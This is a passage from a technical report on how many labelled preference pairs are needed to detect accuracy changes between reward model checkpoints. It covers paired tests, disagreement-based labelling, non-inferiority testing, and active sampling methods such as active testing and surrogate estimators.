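| 2 points | 979 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 434 | 870 | 1,740 |
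| 5 points | 155 | 312 | 626 |

The formula n ≈ 7.85 × d/δ² gives a close approximation of the number of pairs needed. Doubling the disagreement rate d doubles that number, and halving the change δ quadruples it. The table entry for d = 5% and a 5-point change is an extreme case in which every disagreement favours the same checkpoint.

An unpaired test of a 2-point change at 80% accuracy needs about 6,300 pairs for each checkpoint. If the checkpoints score different pairs, the team has to label about 12,600 pairs, more than six times as many as the paired test needs.

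The team has about half the pairs it needs. With 1,000 pairs, the power to detect a 2-point change is only about 50%. The exact test needs roughly 2/δ more pairs than the formula gives, or 100 more for a 2-point change.

Card and colleagues (2020) simulated the same case, with two models that agree on 90% of examples and differ by 2 points. They found a power of about 25% with 500 examples and nearly 80% with 2,000. The formula gives slightly higher values, 29% and 81%, and an exact or continuity-corrected test would account for the gap. With 500 examples, the statistically significant differences were on average 1.9 times too large, so a true gain of 2 points would typically appear as almost 4.

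Kotawala checked the method on real results from three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, repeatedly drawing samples of the prescribed size. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. With samples a fifth smaller, it did so in about 70%.

### Miller's general formula

Miller's sample-size formula also covers models that can give different answers to the same question:

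n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' underlying success rates. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances from random sampling of answers, and K_A and K_B are the number of runs per question. A reward model that outputs a score has practically no sampling noise, so the σ terms drop out and ω² is d − δ². The formula then gives about 1,954 pairs for the running example. This differs from the McNemar result by six pairs because McNemar's threshold uses d, the variance when there is no true change, while Miller uses d − δ² throughout.

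The σ terms matter for reward models that write out their reasoning. Suppose half of the 10% disagreement comes from random sampling, so that ω² is 0.05 and the two σ² terms add up to 0.05. Running each checkpoint five times per pair and averaging cuts the σ² total to 0.01, and the requirement falls from 1,960 labelled pairs to about 1,180. Repeated runs help more when comparing two checkpoints than when measuring the accuracy of one. Testing both checkpoints on the same pairs removes most of the variation between easy and hard pairs, so sampling noise makes up a larger share of what is left.

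Software can easily give the wrong number. Evalci's default power calculation is unpaired, so it would ask for about 6,300 pairs. Kotawala describes an error in the other direction. Someone with an unpaired calculator such as G\*Power might multiply its output by (1 − r) to allow for pairing, but the calculator's figure already covers only one model's variance. The result is half the correct size. For models with 65% and 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3, it is 515 questions when the test needs 1,028. The team would end up with about 980 pairs and a power near 50%. (Kotawala also calls Miller's formula unpaired, but ω² includes the covariance between the models.)

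### The smallest change a test set can detect

Often the test set already exists and the useful calculation runs the other way. The minimum detectable difference is approximately

δ_min ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n) = 2.80 × √(d/n)

| Test set | Pairs | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, smallest subset | 28 | none | none | none |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 456 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points | 5.9 points |
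| The team's test set | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| RewardBench, all main pairs | 2,985 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |

RewardBench as a whole is large enough for the team's 2-point target if d is 10%, but not if d is 20%. These figures are for plain accuracy over all pairs; an average of subset scores is usually less precise. The PPE figures are slightly too low because they include tied votes. If a quarter of the votes were ties, 0.7 would become 0.8.

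At d = 10%, the team cannot reliably detect any change on the 28-pair subset. It should expect about three disagreement pairs, and the exact test requires at least six, all favouring the same checkpoint, to reach the 5% level. A drop on a subset this small is a reason to read the affected pairs and perhaps collect more like them.

A test on the total can miss a regression confined to one subset. Kübler and colleagues compare several ways to combine subsets. Adding up the disagreement counts works best when accuracy falls in every subset. When accuracy falls in only one subset, it is better to take the largest standardised drop and compare it with the largest drop that chance alone produces in simulations.

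The minimum detectable difference depends on how often the two methods being compared disagree, so a benchmark has no single value. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering methods, two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, with 18 favoring one and 17 the other, which gave a minimum detectable difference of 8.3 points. Other pairs of methods disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. A 3.0-point gain in one of those pairs was better evidence of a real difference than a 3.5-point gain in a pair that disagreed more often.

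Card and colleagues drew attention to this problem in natural language processing by estimating minimum detectable differences for the tasks in GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language understanding, and comparing them with the gains that papers had claimed. On MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, the minimum detectable improvement over the best existing model was 1.6 points, while the average claimed gain was 0.6. They predicted that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power. The models and the benchmark are now outdated, but reward model test sets are similar in size.

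### Estimating the disagreement rate without labels

The formula requires d before the team has labelled any pairs. Because d depends only on how the checkpoints rank the responses, the team can estimate it by running both checkpoints on unlabelled pairs and counting how often their rankings differ.

If the two checkpoints disagree on 200 of 2,000 unlabelled pairs, the estimated disagreement rate d is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 8.7% to 11.3%. Detecting a 2-point change would then require 1,700 to 2,200 labelled pairs, a range narrow enough to set a budget. Estimating d this way takes 8,000 scores and no human time. The unlabelled pairs must come from the same source as the test set, since d can be much higher on close pairs than on easy ones.

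In RewardBench 2's best-of-four format, counting different choices overestimates the disagreement that matters, because both choices may be wrong.

Results on an earlier labelled set can also be used to estimate how often two checkpoints will agree. Card and colleagues compared 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and found a correlation of 0.99 between two models' agreement on the validation questions and their agreement on the test questions.

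Published accuracies alone are much less useful because they give only a range for the disagreement rate, d. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests, gives the minimum as the difference between the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, and the maximum, if the two tests' errors are unrelated, as p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. For accuracies of 80% and 78%, d could be anywhere from 2% to 33%, and the number of pairs needed from about 390 to 6,500.

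Overestimating d can be expensive because it increases the number of pairs required. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a clinical study from Nairobi, used the same formula to plan its sample size and obtained d by adding the two tools' error rates, which assumes the tools never miss the same patient. For the team's checkpoints, this method would give d = 42% and require more than 8,000 pairs.

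### Small retrainings and new base models

A checkpoint trained on slightly more data than its predecessor should rank most pairs the same way. A reward model built on a different base model (the language model that developers copy and train to give scores) has different knowledge and tendencies, so it may rank far more pairs differently even if its accuracy is the same.

Evidence from reward models supports this, although it comes from scores and choices among many responses, not from disagreement on pairs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained base models that differed only in random seed, then made several reward models from each. For a given task and model size, the reward models had nearly equal accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. Yet when two reward models from different base models each picked the best of 16 responses, they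 chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared a base model agreed more.

Reward models that share a base can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models with the same frozen base and training data, in which only the final scoring part was trained separately. They gave the same responses substantially different scores. Some of that variation may shift the scores of both responses in a pair equally, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

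Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its family, compared with how other reward models rank it. If a test set pairs responses from the old family with responses from the new one, switching bases will tend to reverse the ranking of some of those pairs.

Researchers have directly measured how often two ordinary language models disagree, meaning that only one of them answers a question correctly. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning the same model changed the outcome on 1.3% of questions, and that different hardware or serving software changed it on 2.4% to 2.8%. Most versions with reduced numerical precision differed from the original on 3% to 13% of questions, and a version with many of its weights removed differed on 21%. In Singh's larger collection of compressed models, median disagreement was 12%, and half of the comparisons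 fell between 6.4% and 22.5%.

A high disagreement rate does not by itself show that a model has got worse. Two of Kübler and colleagues' modified models each differed from the original on about 9% of questions. One had lost 0.8 points of accuracy, a clear regression on 25,282 questions, and the other had lost nothing. Singh made 1,707 comparisons, each between one compressed model and its original on one task. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

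Kotawala published disagreement counts for neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The table shows five of those comparisons and the HellaSwag example. The required size is the test-set size needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one.

| Models | Only first right | Only second right | Gap (points) | Disagreement rate | Questions required | Exact p-value |
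|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calme-3.1 and CalmeRys | 284 | 76 | 1.73 | 3.0% | 778 | below 0.001 |
| calme-3.2 and calme-3.1 | 253 | 111 | 1.18 | 3.0% | 1,697 | below 0.001 |
| Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz | 1,680 | 1,454 | 1.88 | 26.0% | 5,787 | below 0.001 |
| gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B (HellaSwag) | 295 | 249 | 0.46 | 5.4% | 20,255 | 0.054 |
| CalmeRys and calme-2.4-rys | 32 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.4% | 34,092 | 0.126 |
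| Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5 | 1,449 | 1,439 | 0.08 | 24.0% | 2,727,127 | 0.867 |

The first and third comparisons have similar gaps, but the third needs more than seven times as many questions. The calme models, which seem closely related judging by their names, disagree on 3% of questions or fewer, while Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz disagree on 26%. If reward models behave similarly, detecting a 2-point change might take about 590 pairs after a light retraining with d = 3%, and about 4,900 after a change of base with d = 25%. The running example's 10% lies between these cases, and a team should replace it with its own measurement for each comparison.

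Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro has too few questions to detect the difference between models in four of the nine neighbouring pairs on its leaderboard, or six of the nine after allowing for clustering by subject. In the 40 comparisons on smaller tests, the tests had too few questions to detect any of the gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, but enough to detect every gap above 5 points.

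The HellaSwag comparison needs 20,255 questions even though its p-value is close to 0.05 with half that number. If the true gap were exactly the observed 0.46 points, a new sample of 10,042 questions would give a significant result only about half the time. A required size calculated from a small observed gap is also very uncertain, because different results on a few questions can change it severalfold. When planning a test, the team should therefore put the smallest change it cares about into the formula, not the gap it saw last time.

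## Which pairs need a label when two checkpoints are compared?

The team needs about 1,960 pairs to detect a 2-point change, and it has labelled 1,000. Of the other 960, it only needs to label the minority that the two checkpoints rank differently. When both checkpoints rank a pair the same way, they are either both right or both wrong, so the label can't affect the difference in their accuracy. The team can find the pairs that need a label by running both checkpoints on a pool of unlabelled pairs.

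The proof takes one line. Let q be the share of disagreement pairs on which the new checkpoint is right. The two checkpoints agree on a share 1 − d of all pairs, which contribute 0. A share dq contributes +1 because only the new checkpoint is right, and a share d(1 − q) contributes −1 because only the old one is. The average is

δ = (1 − d) × 0 + dq × 1 + d(1 − q) × (−1) = d(2q − 1)

In the team's table d is 0.10 and q is 0.60, so δ is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 points.

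Labelling only the disagreement pairs in a given pool produces exactly the same two disagreement counts as labelling every pair, and therefore the same estimate, standard error and McNemar's test result. The denominator of the estimate must still be the number of pairs scored. Dividing 60 − 40 by the 100 labelled pairs, rather than the 1,000 scored, would give a difference of 20 points instead of 2.

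### The number of labels

In the running example, both checkpoints score about 1,960 pairs and people label about 195 of them. In general, the number of labels is d times the number of pairs scored, which gives

labels ≈ 7.85 × (d/δ)²

Halving the disagreement rate halves the number of pairs to score and quarters the number to label, so the saving is greatest for small updates. For a 2-point change:

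| Disagreement rate | Pairs scored | Pairs labelled | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 590 | 18 | 97% |
| 5% | 979 | 49 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,960 | 196 | 90% |
| 20% | 3,920 | 784 | 80% |
| 25% | 4,900 | 1,230 | 75% |

The first row needs only 18 labels because, with a 2-point change at 3% disagreement, about 15 of them favour the same checkpoint, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

The team could also use the same budget to detect smaller changes. At 10% disagreement, 1,000 labels cover every disagreement pair in a pool of 10,000, which is enough to detect a change as small as 0.9 points. If the team spread those labels over both agreement and disagreement pairs, the smallest detectable change would be 2.8 points.

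*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) applied this rule to a system that automatically tests each new version of a machine learning model. With 10% of predictions changed and an error tolerance of 1 point, the system needs 2,188 labels per version. The formula above gives 785 for a 1-point change. Renggli and colleagues need more labels because they allow the test to be wrong only once in 10,000 and use a worst-case bound instead of a bell curve.

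If the pool contains more disagreement pairs than the team can afford to label, the team can label a random sample of them and estimate q from the sample and d from the whole pool. Choosing the most striking disagreements would bias the estimate of q. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such disagreements to compare ten reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. For every two models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the models' score gaps differed most and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judge them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer in the RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues, came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs. This method can expose weaknesses and rank models with few labels, but its win rates come from extreme cases and can't be used to estimate q.

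### Recovering each checkpoint's accuracy

Labels on only the pairs where the two checkpoints disagree show the difference in their accuracy, but not how accurate either one is. If both checkpoints have started to fail in the same way on a new kind of prompt, the test will not reveal it.

Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, compared old and new versions of a neural network that screens recordings from implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The two versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those, 93% fewer than the full set. To estimate the new network's specificity, the share of recordings without atrial fibrillation that it correctly rejects, they took the old network's specificity of 72.7% from an earlier study and added the difference found among the disagreements.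 Expressing that difference as a percentage also required an assumption about how many of the 4,302 recordings showed atrial fibrillation, and they used 61.5% from the same study.

The new network's estimated accuracy was 87.5%, close to the 88.9% it scored on a separate, fully labelled set of 1,372 recordings. But the old network scored 81.4% on that second set, well above the assumed 72.7%. The estimated gain was 14.8 points, while the gain measured on the second set was 7.5. The two sets came from different patients, which may explain part of the difference, but an old accuracy figure doesn't always hold on new data.

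The calculation is simpler for pairwise accuracy because the new checkpoint's accuracy is the old one's plus δ, with no assumption about prevalence. If the team doubts the old figure still holds, it can label a random sample of the agreement pairs. In the running example, 200 such labels would estimate each checkpoint's accuracy to within about 5 points. Any error in that estimate shifts both accuracies equally, so δ doesn't change.

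### Certifying that an update causes no regression

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a full testing procedure, DISCERN, on the same identity. The operator first sets a non-inferiority margin, ε, which is the largest loss of accuracy they will accept. Both models then run on incoming data until there is enough evidence for a verdict of "safe", meaning the loss is smaller than ε, or "regression", meaning the new model is worse by any amount. If the loss is between zero and ε, either verdict is correct.

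The first stage uses no labels. The accuracy difference cannot exceed d, so the update is safe if the upper confidence limit for d is below ε. Suppose the team accepts a loss of up to 2 points and a lightly retrained checkpoint disagrees with the old one on 10 of 1,000 unlabelled pairs. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval for d is 1.8%, so the team can adopt the checkpoint without labelling any pairs. With 10% disagreement, the team has to go on to the second stage.

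In the second stage, DISCERN labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights each result by the inverse of its chance of being selected, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Its confidence interval for the loss stays valid however often the operator checks it. DISCERN returns "safe" once the whole interval lies below ε and "regression" once the whole interval lies above zero.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

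- Two models that make the same prediction incur the same loss.
- The data are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- The decision to label a case uses only information available before the label. Labelling a case because a user complained about it would bias the estimate.

Balachandran excludes preference and reward losses because they can depend on scores or a judge's verdict as well as the prediction. But pairwise accuracy on fixed pairs meets the first assumption, since the prediction is which response ranks higher and the human label determines whether it is right. The loss used to train reward models doesn't meet it, because that loss depends on the size of the score gap. For losses that change smoothly with the score, Balachandran offers a looser version that replaces the disagreement rate with the average change in score.

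#### Bounds on the number of labels

Ignoring logarithmic factors, DISCERN needs at most a constant times (d²/ε² + d/ε) labels. When d is well above ε, the first term dominates and the bound grows quadratically, as in the team's formula.

Balachandran also proves that no other method's label requirement can grow more slowly. He compares two situations with identical inputs and predictions. In one, the disagreements split evenly between the models, and in the other they favour the old model just enough to make the loss equal to ε. Unlabelled data and labels on agreements look the same in both situations, so only labels on disagreements help distinguish them. Each of these labels is like one toss of a coin that is either fair or has a bias of ε/d, and finding out which takes a number of tosses proportional to (d/ε)².

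With an error rate α, the resulting minimum is (d²/4ε²) × ln(1/(2.4α)) labels on average. A method that doesn't check where the models disagree before labelling needs at least 1/d times as many. For d = 10%, ε = 2 points and α = 5%, the two minimums are 13 and 133 labels. Both are far too low to use as budgets, but they show that the tenfold saving at 10% disagreement is inherent in the problem.

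#### Measured disagreement rates

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 715 pairs of old and new classifiers for text, documents and images. In most pairs, only the final layer had changed.

| Update | Median disagreement rate | Median loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven harmless types, such as a new random seed, slightly different data or lower numerical precision | 0% to about 0.3% | about 0 |
| Retraining with 10% of labels corrupted | 0.5% | 0.05 points |
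| Retraining with 30% of labels corrupted | 1.5% | 0.8 points |
| Retraining with 40% of labels corrupted in a fifth of the classes | 1.8% | 0.9 points |
| Compressing the final layer by halving its rank | 15.1% | 14.1 points |

A reward model team should budget for higher rates than those in the first row. Balachandran compared another 70 pairs, using language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters fine-tuned as classifiers, and found disagreement as high as 31%. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* also differ substantially in the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which an equal shift in both scores would leave unchanged, but the paper doesn't report how many rankings flipped.

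#### Results of the experiments

In the main experiment, DISCERN's 95% interval excluded the true loss at some point in 1 of 4,290 runs. DISCERN detected 651 of 660 regressions of 2 points or more within 5,000 examples, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 runs where the new model was no worse.

With a margin of 1 point, 56% of the 1,672 runs on acceptable updates used no labels. The 163 with too much disagreement for the label-free stage used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when every example was labelled. A smaller comparison, on 29 acceptable updates with 1% to 20% disagreement, shows that most of the saving comes from choosing examples only among the disagreements. Labelling everything took a median of 2,098 labels, using a judge model to pick informative examples from the whole stream took 1,949, and DISCERN, which used the same judge only on disagreements, took 70.

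With a 1-point margin, the number of labels in the experiments grew in proportion to d rather than quadratically, because the intervals needed roughly the same number of scored examples whatever d was. DISCERN needed about 200 labels for each percentage point of disagreement, which implies about 2,000 at 10% disagreement, compared with 785 for a fixed-size test of a 1-point change. The two procedures give different guarantees, so the comparison is loose, but a team that sets its sample size in advance can expect to label fewer pairs at that level of disagreement than it would with DISCERN.

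### Measures other than accuracy

The cancellation works because every pair has equal weight in both checkpoints' accuracy. It also works for an average of subset accuracies if the team calculates δ separately in each subset. It fails for the F1 score, which is often used to evaluate classifiers when one class is rare. A team might use F1 if it flagged unsafe responses based on a reward model's scores. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged items, divided by the sum of the number of items that should be flagged and the number that the model flags.

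*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026), from November 2026, gives a counterexample with ten items, four of them truly positive. Classifiers A and B both flag three items and both pass four. On the remaining three, A flags all and B flags none, and labels show that only one of these is positive. B is therefore right on two of the three disagreements and leads by 10 points in accuracy. The F1 ranking depends on where the other three positives are:

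| Location of the other three positives | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the items both pass | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the items both flag | 0.80 | 0.86 |

An item that both classifiers flag correctly adds the same amount to the numerator of each classifier's precision. But A flags six items and B flags three, so the denominators differ and the shared item doesn't cancel when we subtract one precision from the other.

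The remedy is to label some agreements too. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 items. They needed 55 labels on average for the disagreements, and about 67 more to determine exactly which classifier had the higher F1, using the most efficient of their three labelling orders. Accepting a choice that might be up to 0.01 worse reduced the extra labels to 20.

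Measures that depend on a model's confidence can need far more labels than accuracy does. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, studied one that penalises an error more heavily the more confident the classifier was. In all 108 comparisons, labelling only the items on which the two classifiers disagreed was enough to determine which was more accurate, but not which was better by this measure. That took labels for at least 56% of the pool on average. A team that treats the size of a reward model's score gap as its confidence, perhaps to discard close pairs, would face the same problem.

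### Ties

A checkpoint may give both responses the same score, though this is rare for reward models that output decimals. *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of models that rate research ideas, found that language models restricted to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40% to 60% of pairs. The rule for scoring ties can change a ranking. On *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test for video reward models, one model with 21% ties moves from seventh to second when ties are dropped instead of counted as errors.

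If both checkpoints tie on a pair, they get the same credit and the pair needs no label. If only one ties, the pair needs a label because the other checkpoint may be right or wrong. Under the half-credit rule that *IRPM* (2026) uses for its own reward model, such a pair adds plus or minus one half to the sum.

People can also judge two responses equally good. If such a pair gives both checkpoints the same credit, it adds zero to the difference in accuracy but stays in the denominator. Benchmarks such as PPE leave tied pairs out of accuracy altogether, so the denominator depends on how many of the unlabelled agreement pairs are ties. If 200 of the team's 1,000 pairs were ties, all outside the 100 disagreements that split 60–40, the difference would be 2.5 points instead of 2. The direction of the change and the result of McNemar's test would stay the same.

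Ties also use up labels. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21% between closely matched language models in votes from Chatbot Arena. If 20% of disagreement pairs were labeled as ties, the team would have to label about 244 pairs to get 195 decisions.

### Choosing the pool

Both d and q describe the pool, so the result applies to real use only if the pool resembles the pairs found there. On a pool of easy pairs, the checkpoints will rarely disagree and will look interchangeable. Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models tends to grow as a language model trains against one of them, because its responses move away from those in the preference data. Pairs collected before that training may therefore understate how much the checkpoints disagree after it.

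Balachandran tested 95% intervals on data that changed during a test. The intervals missed the running average of the true loss in 6.4% of runs when the mix changed gradually and in 15.9% when it changed in sudden bursts. Restarting the interval every 2,000 examples cut the miss rates to 0.01% and 6.5% of intervals. For a reward model, the simplest protection is to draw the pool at random from recent prompts, with responses from the language model that the new checkpoint will score.

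### Reusing stored labels

Because labels carry over from one test to the next, the 1,000 pairs that the team has already labelled count in full towards the 1,960 it needs. It can draw 960 more from the same source, run both checkpoints on them and label only the 96 or so disagreements. (It should fix this plan before looking at the first 1,000 results.)

The next checkpoint will disagree with its predecessor on a different set of pairs, some of which will already have labels. The number already labeled depends on whether disagreements are spread evenly across the pool or concentrated in close pairs. The table shows a pool of 1,960 pairs that starts with no labels, where each checkpoint disagrees with the one before it on 10% of pairs. In the last column, all disagreements fall at random within the same half of the pool.

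| Test | New labels without storage | New labels, disagreements spread evenly | New labels, disagreements in half the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Second | 196 | 176 | 157 |
| Fifth | 196 | 129 | 80 |
| Tenth | 196 | 76 | 26 |
| Total for ten tests | 1,960 | 1,277 | 875 |

Without storage, ten tests cost as much as labelling the whole pool once.

Stored labels also allow some comparisons without new labelling. Suppose a team has labelled every pair that checkpoints 1 and 2 rank differently, and every pair that 2 and 3 rank differently. If 1 and 3 rank a pair in opposite orders, checkpoint 2 must disagree with one of them, because there are only two possible orders, so the pair already has a label. The same argument extends to longer chains, so a team that labels every disagreement between neighbouring checkpoints can compare any two versions in its history without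 new labels. This helps the team catch a series of losses that were each too small to detect in their own test.

Pairs on which checkpoints disagree are more common among the stored labels than in the pool, so a checkpoint's accuracy on those labels alone is a poor estimate of its overall accuracy. The team also has to keep the stored labels out of the training data.

Repeated use also makes a pool less reliable because developers learn from each result and begin to favour changes that happen to suit those pairs. Renggli and colleagues calculate that testing 32 successive versions, with at most 10% of predictions changed, requires about 29,000 examples if developers never see the results and 67,000 if they see a pass or fail each time. Their system counts the tests and signals that a new set is needed when the limit is reached. Developers can then use the old set for tuning.

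## Can the most informative pairs be chosen without biasing the result?

To compare two checkpoints, a team can label every disagreement pair in its pool. It needs another way to choose pairs if it can't afford that many labels or if it wants to measure one checkpoint's accuracy. Spending a small budget on the pairs the reward model is least sure about makes the model look less accurate than it is.

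In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 unlabelled pairs, the reward model's two scores are far apart on 7,500 pairs, and it ranks 90% of these correctly. The scores are close on the other 2,500, and it ranks only half of these correctly, so its accuracy on the whole pool is 80%. A team that labels 200 pairs, all from the close group, will measure about 50%. This error is selection bias, and labelling more close pairs doesn't reduce it.

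The team can remove the bias by weighting each label by the inverse of the probability of selecting its pair. Suppose it labels 100 close pairs and 100 clear pairs. Each close pair had a 1 in 25 chance of selection, so its label stands for 25 pairs. Each clear pair had a 1 in 75 chance, so its label stands for 75. The reward model gets about 50 close pairs and 90 clear pairs right. The unweighted accuracy is 140 / 200, or 70%. The weighted accuracy is (50 × 25 + 90 × 75) / 10,000, or 80%.

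The table compares four ways to spend 200 labels, using average results over many repetitions.

| Clear pairs labelled | Close pairs labelled | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Standard error of the weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 150 (random sample) | about 50 | 80% | 80% | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 70% | 80% | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 190 | 52% | 80% | 7.2 points |
| 0 | 200 | 50% | none | none |

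Very small selection probabilities make the estimate unstable. With only ten clear labels, each stands for 750 pairs, so a single error among them lowers the estimated accuracy by 7.5 points. Those 200 labels are about as informative as 31 random ones. If there are no clear labels, weighting cannot correct for the missing pairs.

A test set built from the old checkpoint's failures also biases the comparison. In the team's two-by-two table, the old checkpoint ranks 220 of 1,000 pairs incorrectly. The new checkpoint corrects 60 of those 220, so it scores 27% on them while the old one scores 0%. The new checkpoint also gets 40 pairs wrong that the old one ranks correctly, but a test set of old failures excludes those pairs and so can't detect a regression.

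### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, built a full procedure around this kind of weighting. For a reward model it would work as follows:

1. The team collects a pool of N unlabelled pairs and decides to label M of them.
2. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts which response in each pair people would prefer, with a probability.
3. The team draws a pair at random. Each pair's chance of selection is proportional to the surrogate's probability that the reward model is wrong about it.
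4. Someone labels the pair, and the team records whether the reward model was wrong.
5. The team can retrain the surrogate on the labels so far. It then draws the next pair from those that remain.

The estimated error rate is a weighted average of the M results:

error rate ≈ (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ

vₘ = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

Here Lₘ is 1 if the reward model was wrong on the m-th pair and 0 if it was right, and qₘ is the probability of drawing that pair at that step. If every remaining pair is equally likely to be drawn, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), all the weights are 1 and the formula gives an ordinary average. In the example pool, an accurate surrogate would make a close pair 2.5 times as likely as average to be drawn and a clear pair half as likely. On the first of 200 draws, the close pair would have a weight of 0.41 and the clear pair a weight of 1.98.

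A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every pair has some chance of selection. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum selection probability so that no weight becomes very large.

In tests on image classifiers, the method matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter of the labels on two simpler datasets and about half on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. These results are for estimating a loss that depends on the classifier's confidence. The reduction in labels was similar for estimating accuracy.

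The savings are smaller for a reward model with 80% accuracy. In the example pool, drawing pairs in proportion to their error probability gives a variance of 0.16 per label, the same as random sampling, because the occasional error on a clear pair has a large weight. Drawing in proportion to the square root of the error probability reduces the variance to 0.13, which cuts the number of labels needed by about 18%. Larger savings require a pool in which the model is almost never wrong on most items.

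The reward model's own score gap already gives a measure of its uncertainty, but relying on it is risky. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate because its uncertainty doesn't reveal the mistakes it makes confidently. For one neural network trained on 250 images, selecting test examples by the network's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, a simpler kind of model that made different mistakes. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a surrogate with a different base model.

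In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. They never retrained it, and it could be a tenth of the size of the model under test. Across four text classification tasks, the typical squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling.

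Berrada and colleagues' method failed in one case, on a set of film review sentences with many wrong labels. Of the 45 sentences with the highest loss under the tested model, 75% were mislabeled. Active testing selects items where the model seems likely to be wrong, so it also tends to select items where the label is wrong. When Berrada and colleagues removed the high-loss sentences, the problem disappeared. Preference labels are often disputed, so a reward model team should expect the same difficulty.

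The team also needs to know how precise its estimate is, but the usual standard error doesn't apply to weighted, adaptively chosen labels. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error by resampling the weighted results from a single run. Their approximate 95% intervals for this error contained the true value 88% of the time, which is good enough for a diagnostic but a weak basis for a release decision.

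### Active Surrogate Estimators

Active testing uses the surrogate only to choose pairs. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) also uses it to calculate the result. For each item in the pool, labelled or not, the surrogate predicts the probability that the tested model is wrong. The average of these probabilities is the estimated error rate, and the labels are used only to train the surrogate.

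The labels no longer enter the average directly, so they need no weights and the team can pick pairs by any rule. Kossen and colleagues pick the item whose label would give the surrogate the most information about the tested model's loss. This avoids labeling items that are uncertain but have little effect on the estimate. The method is also less sensitive to noisy labels, since a wrong label can't receive a huge weight.

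In exchange, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Kossen and colleagues split the error into parts due to the limited size of the pool, the limits of the type of surrogate, and imperfect training of the surrogate. In their experiment, the first two together made up less than 0.04% of the total, so the estimate's accuracy depended almost entirely on how well the surrogate was trained.

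When the test images resembled the training images, the surrogate method estimated three classifiers' losses more precisely than active testing did, without using any test labels. In a harder experiment, a digit classifier's training data contained no sevens. The surrogate method again did best if the researchers kept retraining the surrogate on new labels, but did poorly without retraining. With the fixed surrogates of Berrada and colleagues, which take little compute, the surrogate method was clearly worse than active testing in most comparisons.

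A regression test is meant to catch faults that may be new, so it resembles the case of the missing sevens. A surrogate trained on older preference data may not predict such faults, and a 2-point error in its estimate would be as large as the change the team wants to detect.

### Sampling to compare two checkpoints

The best pairs for measuring one model's accuracy aren't the best for comparing two. In 2012, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived the selection probabilities that give a comparison the most power for a fixed number of labels. They showed that maximum power in large samples requires the smallest possible variance in the estimated difference. For a pool of equally weighted pairs, the selection probability should be proportional to

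√( expected value of (D − δ)² )

As before, D is +1 if only the new checkpoint is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise, and δ is the true accuracy difference.

For an agreement pair, D is always 0 and the formula gives |δ|, or 0.02 in the running example. For a disagreement pair on which the new checkpoint is right with probability s, it gives

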